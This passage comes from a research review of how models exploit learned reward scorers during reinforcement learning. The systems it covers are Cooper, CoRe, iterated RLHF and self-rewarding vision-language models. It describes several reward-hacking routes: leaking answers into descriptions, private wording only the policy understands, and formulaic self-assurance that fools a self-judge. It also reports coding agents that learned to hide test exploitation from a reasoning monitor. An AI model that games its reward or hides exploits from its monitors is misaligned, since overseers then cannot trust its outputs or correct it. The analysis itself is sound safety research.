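It is less clear why the updates worked. The negative examples are altered versions of correct solutions, not the responses that had fooled VerifyRM. If the policy had found a kind of nonsense that earned a high score, Cooper would not have labelled it as wrong. The updates may instead have made VerifyRM's scores depend more on the final answer, or changed VerifyRM too often for the policy to exploit any one weakness for long. Hong and colleagues could separate the effect of tracking the policy from that of extra training by updating VerifyRM equally often on pairs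 made from the original policy's responses.

VerifyRM scored 89.4% on a benchmark of mathematical answers before reinforcement learning, and stayed around 89.7% while Cooper updated it. Accuracy on this benchmark would therefore not have revealed that training against the fixed and updated versions had opposite results.

Cooper beat the rule-based checker by only about half a point, which is unsurprising because the checker helps choose every training pair. The learned scorer mainly adds the ability to recognise correct answers in formats that the checker misses. Free descriptions of images have no such checker, but stored annotations might serve a similar purpose. A program could accept a description that states "GE = 10" word for word, and a language model could change the number to create a negative example. Such pairs would train the scorer to detect wrong values for annotated facts,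 but not invented details that the annotations don't cover.

### CoRe refits the scorer to a video generator

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied fixed and updated scorers for a model that generates video from text. The generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, turns random noise into a video over many small steps. It works on *latents*, compressed arrays of numbers that a decoder turns into frames at the end. The scorer rates the latents directly, which avoids the computation needed to decode them.

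They first trained the generator against a fixed scorer, with an extra loss on real videos to keep it from drifting:

| Update | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Score of real videos | Score of generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos with substantial motion. The reward rose while most of the videos became nearly static. Without the extra loss, the reward levelled off near 0.95 within about 20 updates, and the videos collapsed by update 100.

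Su and colleagues attribute this to "distributional escape". When they plotted the internal features the scorer uses to calculate its rating, the generated videos had moved into a region where scores were uniformly high, almost completely separate from the real videos. This is more direct evidence of a shift than any of the VLM experiments described so far provides.

But the scorer had weaknesses before training. At update 0, it gave generated videos a higher average score than real ones, which is a mistake if real videos are better, as CoRe assumes. Su and colleagues also compared four scorers that read different layers of the generator's network. The more closely a scorer's ratings correlated with the imaging quality of generated videos, the longer the generator trained before dynamic degree fell below 30%. This took 850 updates with the highest correlation (0.54) and 290 with the lowest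 (0.37). The evidence is limited to four scorers, but it suggests that a scorer's initial quality affects how soon it fails.

CoRe makes ten updates to the scorer for every update to the generator. The scorer learns from three videos for each prompt: a good real one ($x^+$), a poor real one ($x^-$) and a new one from the generator ($\hat x$). If $\ell$ is the score before conversion to a probability, the loss is

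$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big)+0.5\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

The first term lowers the generated video's score relative to the good real one. The second trains the scorer to rank the two real videos by quality, so it can't succeed just by recognising which videos are real.

No person judges the new videos, so all the human information about quality comes from the original pairs. CoRe assumes that every generated video is worse than the good real one, so the new label records a video's source rather than its quality. This assumption could hold back a generator that had become better than its examples.

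With CoRe, the generator also only needs to match the score of the real video for the same prompt, rather than reach a high absolute score. In 44% of the generator's updates, its video had already reached the real video's score, so the reward had no effect. A further term, the kernel anchor, pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one.

| Training | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality |
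|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Refitted scorer, absolute target, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 |
| Refitted scorer, absolute target, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 |
| Refitted scorer, relative target, step 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 |
| Full CoRe, step 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 |

Even when the scorer was refitted, the generator trained with an absolute target first produced more motion and then almost none, much as it had with the fixed scorer. The relative target prevented this decline over the period tested. Adding the kernel anchor increased motion further, which Su and colleagues attribute to the generator copying the movement in the matching real video.

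The comparison lacks a run that combines a fixed scorer with the relative target and the kernel anchor. If that run also stayed stable, the limits on the reward would explain the stability, rather than the refitting. CoRe's generator also received only about 200 updates, by the schedule that Su and colleagues describe, compared with 1,000 for the generator trained against the fixed scorer.

The size of CoRe's benefit is uncertain too. In the main results, it averages 84.1 over six measures of video quality, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. In a more detailed list in the appendix, two versions of CoRe average 81.0 and 81.4. By the appendix figures, CoRe avoided the collapse but did not improve average quality.

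### From video generators to VLMs

The failure probably wouldn't happen as fast in VLMs. CoRe's generator receives the gradient of the score, which shows what small change to the latents would raise the score fastest. GRPO uses only the scores of responses the policy has already written, so the policy has to find an exploit by sampling it. Su and colleagues add that latents are continuous, whereas a language model can change its output only one token at a time.

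The scorer in these experiments also takes its features from the generator's network, so training the generator can change a video's score even when the video and the scorer's final layers stay the same. The effect on real videos seems small, since their average score moved only from 0.551 to 0.540. A separate VLM judge with fixed weights would not change in this way.

CoRe's way of making labels would be risky for image descriptions. The closest equivalent would rank every description the policy writes below one written by a person. A correct description with more detail than the person's would then count as worse, and the scorer might learn to recognise the policy's style instead of its errors. Negative examples with altered facts, like Cooper's rewritten solutions, would at least connect the label to accuracy.

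In CoRe, new samples and frequent updates did not prevent a collapse when the labels contained little new information about quality and the policy was still being optimized for a higher score. The same could happen with VLMs. Su and colleagues tested only one generator, with 1.3 billion parameters, so the details may differ in larger models, even for video.

### When the policy and the scorer share an error

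Wang and colleagues warn that policies and scorers that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. This is most likely when the labels come from a similar model. Suppose the policy, the scorer and the labelling model all misread a blurred "10" as "12". The policy would output "12", the scorer would give it a high score and the new label would mark it correct, so the shared error would look like success.

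A policy and a judge that share weights, as in SPARK, are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Some disagreement between the scorer and an independent labeller is therefore useful for finding responses that people should check.

Correcting a scorer can also change how a policy hides an exploit. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which a second model monitored the written reasoning of coding agents. Once training penalised what the monitor found, the agents could learn to keep exploiting the tests without mentioning it in their reasoning. A VLM might similarly learn to phrase made-up details more cautiously after a scorer is retrained to detect confidently stated ones, though no experiment described here tests this.

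Wang and colleagues also summarise *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, which found that repeatedly updating the reward model can reduce overoptimisation. The benefit depended on the update method and on which data carried over from one round to the next.

### How the policy shapes the scorer's next training data

Even correct labels may not be enough, because the policy determines which responses receive them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this feedback mathematically. They treat the policy as moving first and the scorer as then fitting itself to the policy's responses. A policy that took the scorer's reaction into account would maximise

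$$r_\phi(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the current score, and $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is the change in the scorer's parameters $\phi$ when response $y$ gets more weight in its training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of change in $\phi$ that would raise the policy's average reward fastest. The second term, called *parameter steering*, therefore estimates how much the response would raise or lower future rewards by changing the scorer.

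If the scorer trains on the true value $U$ with a squared-error loss, a simplified version of the term is

$$-(r_\phi-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$$

If a padded description scores 0.9 but has a true value of 0.2, training that accounts for the scorer's retraining penalizes it in proportion to the difference, 0.7, because retraining will lower its score. Ordinary training omits this penalty, so the policy learns to produce such descriptions for their high current reward. These exploits then dominate the data for the next version of the scorer.

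Correct labels for the policy's current responses may not fix a scorer that is too simple to represent the true objective. Such a scorer has to compromise, and fitting those responses better can make it worse elsewhere. In simulations with small neural networks, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely when the scorer lacked the capacity to represent the true objective, and that a larger scorer could substantially improve ordinary retraining. A VLM judge may have a similar limit. If its visual encoder can't resolve the number on a small label in an image, more examples won't teach the judge to read it.

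Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds an estimate of the missing term to the score. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B and used another copy of the model to label preferences for the scorer. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest adjusted score. A separate model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

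| Version of FPO | Wins against ordinary retraining | Losses | Ties | Wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labeller's preferences to choose responses | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error from recent changes in the scorer | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version has an unfair advantage over ordinary retraining because it uses the labeller's preferences to choose among the eight responses. Its success may mostly reflect that extra information. The second version chooses without consulting the labeller. It compares scores from the two most recent scorers, and a fall in a response's score relative to that of a reference response is treated as a sign that the scorer still overrates the response. Its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided).

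These comparisons show which version did better, but not whether ordinary retraining made the model worse than it was at the start. They also involve only text, a small policy and a scorer with one trainable layer, so they don't show how often this kind of collapse would occur in a large VLM.

### Forgetting earlier exploits

A scorer can also lose a correction it has learned. Once retraining stops padding from raising the score, the policy writes fewer padded descriptions, and they disappear from the new training data. Later updates may then raise their score again, and the policy could return to padding. In one simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the scorer trained on the latest 50 samples and received five new ones at each iteration, so an example of an exploit would drop out after ten of the run's 4,000 iterations.

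Keeping old examples in the training data is an obvious precaution. CoRe keeps its original pairs of real videos, which helps preserve the scorer's general ability to judge quality, but its loss uses only newly generated videos as examples of the generator's mistakes. In Cooper, VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy stayed steady, which suggests that it could still recognise correct answers. But the benchmark was separate from the training run, so the result is only weak evidence of whether VerifyRM would resist an exploit that the policy had abandoned.

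Developers could test for forgetting by saving labelled exploits from each stage of training and rescoring them with every later version of the scorer. If an old exploit's score rose again, they could add examples of it to the next update before the policy rediscovered it.

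## Letting the policy grade its own perception

Retraining a separate scorer takes new labels and extra computation. If the policy reads its own descriptions instead, no separate scorer needs retraining, and the reader changes whenever the policy does. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in Vision-SR1, which they present in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*. In the paper's first abstract, they blamed external signals for distribution shift. Vision-SR1's reward resembles CapRL's, but CapRL's reader is a separate text model with fixed weights.

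### Two passes through the same model

In the first pass, the policy receives an image and a question. It writes a description that should contain everything needed to answer the question, then its reasoning, then an answer. In the second pass, the same policy receives the question and the description but not the image, and answers again. Both passes use the same weights, which are updated afterwards.

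If $c$ is the description, $q$ the question, $a^*$ the correct answer and $f_\theta$ the policy with its current weights $\theta$, the perception reward is

$$r_{\text{visual}}=\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(c,q)=a^*\big]$$

In the first version of the paper, the total reward is

$$r=r_{\text{visual}}+r_{\text{ans}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $r_{\text{ans}}$ rewards a correct answer in the first pass, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the right format and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

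Suppose a bar chart shows 40 visitors on Monday and 55 on Tuesday, and the question is how many more people came on Tuesday. The correct answer is 15.

| Description | Second answer | Perception reward |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's bar reaches 40 and Tuesday's reaches 55 | 15 | 1 |
| Tuesday's bar is taller than Monday's | A guess | Usually 0 |
| Monday's bar reaches 30 and Tuesday's reaches 45 | 15 | 1 |
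| Tuesday had 15 more visitors than Monday | 15 | 1 |

The reward works as intended for the first two descriptions. The third misreads both bars by the same amount, so the errors cancel. Li and colleagues call a description that passes this test "faithful", but passing shows only that the description was enough for this reader to answer this question.

The conference version, *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, gives each reward its own advantage. In the simplest form, each advantage is the reward minus its mean within the group. For the earlier example of four responses to a question about a diagram, ignoring format and assuming that the reader succeeds only with a correct description, this gives:

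| Response | Answer reward | Perception reward | Answer advantage | Perception advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly, answers correctly | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Misreads, guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reads correctly, slips in the arithmetic | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Misreads, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The benefit of separate advantages depends on which tokens receive them. If the perception advantage applies only to the description and the answer advantage only to the rest, training discourages the false description in the second response and reinforces the true one in the third. If every token receives the sum, neither response affects training, as with a single combined reward. The formulas in the later version don't make clear which tokens receive which advantage.

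### What adapts and what stays external

Li and colleagues' description of Vision-SR1 as working without external supervision is true of the reader but not of the correct answers, which come from 24 existing datasets that supplied about 47,000 training questions. Both rewards depend on these answers, which stay fixed throughout training. In the first version, the policy also starts by imitating 9,000 responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is a larger, external model when the policy has 3 billion parameters.

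Like a stored annotation, the answer key stays correct whatever the policy writes, but the reader could become unreliable as descriptions change. In Vision-SR1, the reader changes along with the descriptions, though not necessarily for the better. Nothing in the training rewards the model for rejecting a false description, so the reader adapts only as a side effect of learning to answer questions.

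This also makes the reward harder to interpret. A rising perception reward could mean that the descriptions have improved, or that the reader has become better at answering from poor ones. The second is realistic because Vision-SR1 also improves the model's performance on text alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning without images, the 7B model scored 33.4 before reinforcement learning, 53.4 after answer-only training and 56.1 after Vision-SR1.

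Developers could separate the two effects by saving descriptions and weights from the start of training and testing every combination. These results are invented:

| Correct second answers | Starting reader | Current reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting descriptions | 50% | 62% |
| Current descriptions | 54% | 75% |

The perception reward has risen by 25 points, from 50% to 75%. Giving the old reader the new descriptions raises the reward by only 4 points, and giving the new reader the old descriptions raises it by 12. The other 9 points appear only when the new reader receives the new descriptions. They might come from useful details that the old reader couldn't use, or from wording that only the new reader understands.

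### Writing the answer into the description

The policy receives the question before it describes the image, so it can write the answer into the description, as in the last row of the bar-chart example. The second pass then only has to copy it. Vision-SR1 prompts the second pass to answer based on the description, but doesn't instruct it to reject descriptions that already contain an answer.

If the policy always does this, the second answer always matches the first, so the perception reward becomes a copy of the answer reward and no longer measures perception. The lucky guess in the earlier table would earn both rewards, and the sound reading with an arithmetic slip would earn neither.

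Whether leaking the answer into the description increases the policy's expected reward depends on the policy's abilities. Suppose a leaked answer is correct with probability $a$, and the reader succeeds with an honest description with probability $b$. Leaking then changes the expected perception reward by $a-b$. A policy that has to state the answer before doing any reasoning may have a low $a$, but it can raise $a$ by reasoning inside the description.

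*Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, May 2025) came out before Vision-SR1 and uses a very similar reward. The policy writes a caption, its reasoning and an answer, and a language model then tries to answer the question from the caption alone. A correct answer from the language model adds 0.1 to the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer from the policy and 1 for the right format.

To stop the policy from putting its reasoning or answer in the caption, Xia and colleagues tell the reader to check the caption first. If it contains answers, explanations or words such as "because" and "therefore", the reader should respond with "Hacking Sample". This doesn't match the correct answer, so the caption gets no reward.

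The filter should catch an obvious worked solution, but it is less suited to catching a caption that states the answer as if it were visible in the image, such as "a triangle with an area of 24". Often the answer is visible. If the question is how many people came on Tuesday, a good caption of the bar chart has to include 55, and without the image, the reader can't tell whether the policy read that number or guessed it. Xia and colleagues don't report how often the filter catches leaked answers or rejects honest captions.

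In one experiment with a small fixed KL penalty of 0.008, Xia and colleagues found that the policy wrote a short chain of reasoning in place of the caption and left the reasoning section empty. They call this reward hacking, but attribute it to the pursuit of the accuracy reward rather than the caption reward. The filter may have been a weak deterrent because a caption that fails it loses at most 0.1 in reward, which matters most when the other rewards in a group are equal.

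A larger penalty didn't solve the problem. At 0.04, responses became very long and meaningless by about step 700. This collapse wasn't reward hacking, because the format and caption rewards also fell. The best results came from starting at 0.04 and reducing the penalty to zero along a cosine curve. The penalty drops below 0.008 after about 70% of training on this schedule, so a weak penalty seems to be less harmful late in training than at the start.

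### Is Visionary-R1's reader external?

Visionary-R1's supervision comes from the language-model component of the policy, according to Xia and colleagues' method section, appendix and overview figure caption. Li and colleagues instead describe it as coming from an unspecified external language model. Xia and colleagues' account makes Visionary-R1 an earlier form of self-reward, not an example of the external supervision that Vision-SR1 was meant to replace. They don't say explicitly whether the language-model component's weights are updated during training, but their term "policy model" suggests that they are.

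Their ablation also helps interpret Vision-SR1, because it separates the effect of writing a caption from the effect of rewarding it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a chart dataset for the first two benchmarks below and on a dataset of everyday photographs for the other two.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
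| With a caption first | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| With a caption and the caption reward | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Asking for a caption raised the scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points, and rewarding the caption added another 1.8 to 2.5. The reward may not account for all of that second gain, because the full method also reduces the KL penalty during training, and it is unclear whether the caption-only run did. With a fixed penalty of 0.04, the full method scored 60.9 on MathVista, below the caption-only run.

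### A wording that only the policy understands

The policy could also earn the perception reward with descriptions that other readers can't interpret. In the bar-chart example, it might write "a tall bar" whenever a bar reaches 40 and "a very tall bar" whenever it reaches 55. A person couldn't work out the difference between the bars from these descriptions, but a reader that had learned the same code could.

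Such a code can develop during training. In the first pass, the policy writes its reasoning and answer after the description. When the answer is correct, training reinforces the whole response, including the step from "a tall bar" to the number 40. The reader shares the policy's weights, so it may make the same step even without the image. A reader with fixed weights, such as CapRL's, can't learn a new code this way, although the policy could still find phrases that the reader happens to interpret correctly.

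This exploit is hypothetical, and neither Li and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues report it. It would also cause a different problem from a leaked answer. The policy in the example has read both bars correctly, but its description would be less useful to anyone else, including a person checking why the policy gave its answer.

Two simple tests could reveal these exploits. If an unrelated model is much worse at answering from the descriptions than the policy is, the policy may be using wording that other models can't interpret. Developers could detect leaked answers by asking a new question about the same image and checking whether the original description is enough to answer it. A description that gives both bar heights is enough to work out the total number of visitors over the two days, but one that says only "15 more visitors" is not.

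### What self-reward adds to answer-only training

Li and colleagues compare Vision-SR1 with answer-only training on the same 47,000 questions. They call the answer-only method Vision-R1, after an earlier system. These are averages over seven benchmarks from the version of April 2026:

| Starting model | Untrained | Answer-only training | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
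| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Vision-SR1 did better with all three models, and on every benchmark with both 7B models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a small gain of 1.5 points, with its score on HallusionBench, the test of false visual claims, rising from 66.6 to 68.9. MiMo-VL gained 3.5 points, but 1.6 of those points came from VisNumBench, a test of estimating quantities, where its score rose from 33.5 to 44.6.

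The paper's text compares 52.2 with 44.5, which makes the gain look larger. The original Vision-R1 model, which was trained only on mathematics, scored 44.5. The fair comparison is with the retrained version, which averaged 50.7.

Much of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from the initial imitation stage. The first version reported that stage separately on eight benchmarks, where imitation raised the 3B model's average from 40.8 to 50.8. Answer-only reinforcement learning averaged 50.6, and Vision-SR1 averaged 52.9.

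It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the reward. According to the first version, Vision-R1-style responses contain reasoning and an answer but no separate description. If the retrained baseline kept that format, Vision-SR1 differed from it both in writing a description and in being rewarded for it. In Xia and colleagues' ablation, writing the description had a larger effect than rewarding it.

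None of these comparisons isolates self-reward from external reward. The paper's table includes Perception-R1, which averages 45.2, and Visionary-R1, which averages 33.9, but both are released models trained on other data. Li and colleagues didn't retrain them because they considered the external annotations and supervision undisclosed. But Xiao and colleagues name Gemini-2.5-Pro as the source of Perception-R1's annotations, and Visionary-R1 doesn't need an external model. Visionary-R1 also has only 3 billion parameters, so its score isn't comparable with the 7B models' scores.

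A more direct experiment would keep everything in Vision-SR1 the same except the reader. One run would use the current policy as the reader, as Vision-SR1 does now, and another would use a copy of the policy saved before training. If distribution shift made the fixed copy exploitable, the reward it gave would keep rising while the success of an independent reader stalled or fell. A third run with a fixed reader from another model family would help show whether sharing weights causes problems of its own.

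Li and colleagues also compared attention to the image before and after training. Vision-SR1 increased it by up to 10.2% in the early and late layers and reduced it in the middle layers. But they compared the trained model with the model before training, so answer-only training might have had the same effect. More attention to an image also doesn't show that the model perceives it more accurately.

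### The language shortcut rate

To test whether the policy still answers without proper visual evidence, Li and colleagues introduce the *language shortcut rate* (LSR). Gemini-2.5-Flash, which played no part in the perception reward, receives the question and the policy's description and tries to answer. The LSR is the share of all samples in which Gemini fails but the policy's own answer was correct:

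$$\text{LSR}=\frac{\#\{\text{insufficient description and correct answer}\}}{\#\{\text{all samples}\}}$$

A lower rate should mean fewer shortcuts. But in the April 2026 version, none of the printed averages matches the seven benchmark scores beside it.

| Model | Printed average | Mean of the seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3B with self-reward | 9.4 | 8.39 |
| 3B without self-reward | 10.4 | 9.11 |
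| 7B with self-reward | 9.8 | 8.73 |
| 7B without self-reward | 10.1 | 8.74 |

The averages may come from an earlier set of eight benchmarks. The first version's main results included an eighth, MM-Vet, which the later version omits. All four printed averages would be correct if the rates on the missing benchmark were about 16% to 20%. In that case, nearly all of the printed difference between the 7B models would come from a benchmark that is no longer in the table.

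Self-reward did not change the 7B model's average LSR on the seven benchmarks shown. The rate fell on three, rose on three and stayed the same on one. The 3B model's average fell by 0.7 percentage points. The claim that self-reward reduces shortcuts therefore has some support at 3B but almost none at 7B.

LSR can also overstate or understate how often the policy takes language shortcuts. The policy can still use the image while it reasons, so it may leave a detail out of the description and then read it from the image. That sample would count as a shortcut even though the policy relied on what it saw. If the description leaks the answer, Gemini can copy it, and the sample doesn't count as a shortcut. A policy that leaked every answer could therefore have an LSR close to zero.

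The LSR is more informative about private wording because Gemini doesn't share the policy's weights. If self-reward had led the 7B model to write descriptions in a private code, Gemini should have failed more often on questions that the policy answered correctly. The average LSR didn't rise, which is weak evidence against widespread private wording after one pass through the training data. Longer training could produce a different result.

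Accuracy on ViLP, a benchmark designed to expose reliance on language, is a more direct measure than the LSR. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Vision-SR1 scored 52.6, compared with 51.3 for answer-only training and 45.1 before reinforcement learning. The 1.3-point gain from self-reward is small, but it doesn't depend on another model's assessment of a description.

### What happens when self-evaluation continues for too long

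In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a text model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on its own judgements for much longer. The model solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It then received each problem with the solution it had written and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". The evaluator used the model's current weights and, unlike Vision-SR1's reader, had no answer key.

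Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the correct answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that it would judge correct even when they were wrong. These solutions became formulaic, and they repeated the final answer many times or insisted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

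An evaluator that changes with the policy can therefore still be hacked. In shorter runs, Rentschler and Roberts compared the live evaluator with a copy of the same model frozen at the start of training and found little difference in accuracy. This is close to the experiment missing for Vision-SR1, but it covered only text and did not compare the two evaluators over the longer run.

Adding other evaluators didn't prevent the collapse either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgements of the live model and three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but the policy eventually found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

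Rentschler and Roberts found that it helped to include the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The reward is a log probability, which may help explain why so few labels were enough. Suppose three of six responses to an unlabelled problem contain an empty assurance that the answer is correct, and this raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are only about ±0.02. On a labelled problem with three right and three wrong answers, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01, which gives advantages of about ±2.3. One labelled group would then have about as much influence as 110 unlabelled ones.

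Standard GRPO would divide by the standard deviation and give advantages of ±1 in both cases. A labelled group would then count no more than any other. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that 1% might not be enough for a VLM trained with standard GRPO.

Vision-SR1 is much better protected against this particular collapse because it checks the second answer to every question against a known one. Persuasive wording earns no reward unless the reader also answers correctly. The results apply more directly to a VLM that rates its own descriptions without an answer key. *Vision-Zero* (Wang et al., 2026) reports a milder problem in VLMs that learn by playing against copies of themselves. Their performance often levels off, but adding verifiable rewards lets it keep improving.

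Self-evaluation can still be useful for qualities that an answer key doesn't cover. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on both correct answers and its own judgement of whether its response was supported by a given passage. On FaithEval, a test in which the passage contradicts common knowledge, accuracy rose to 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for training on correct answers alone. But the average on the ordinary reading tests fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because accuracy on one test, DROP, fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.
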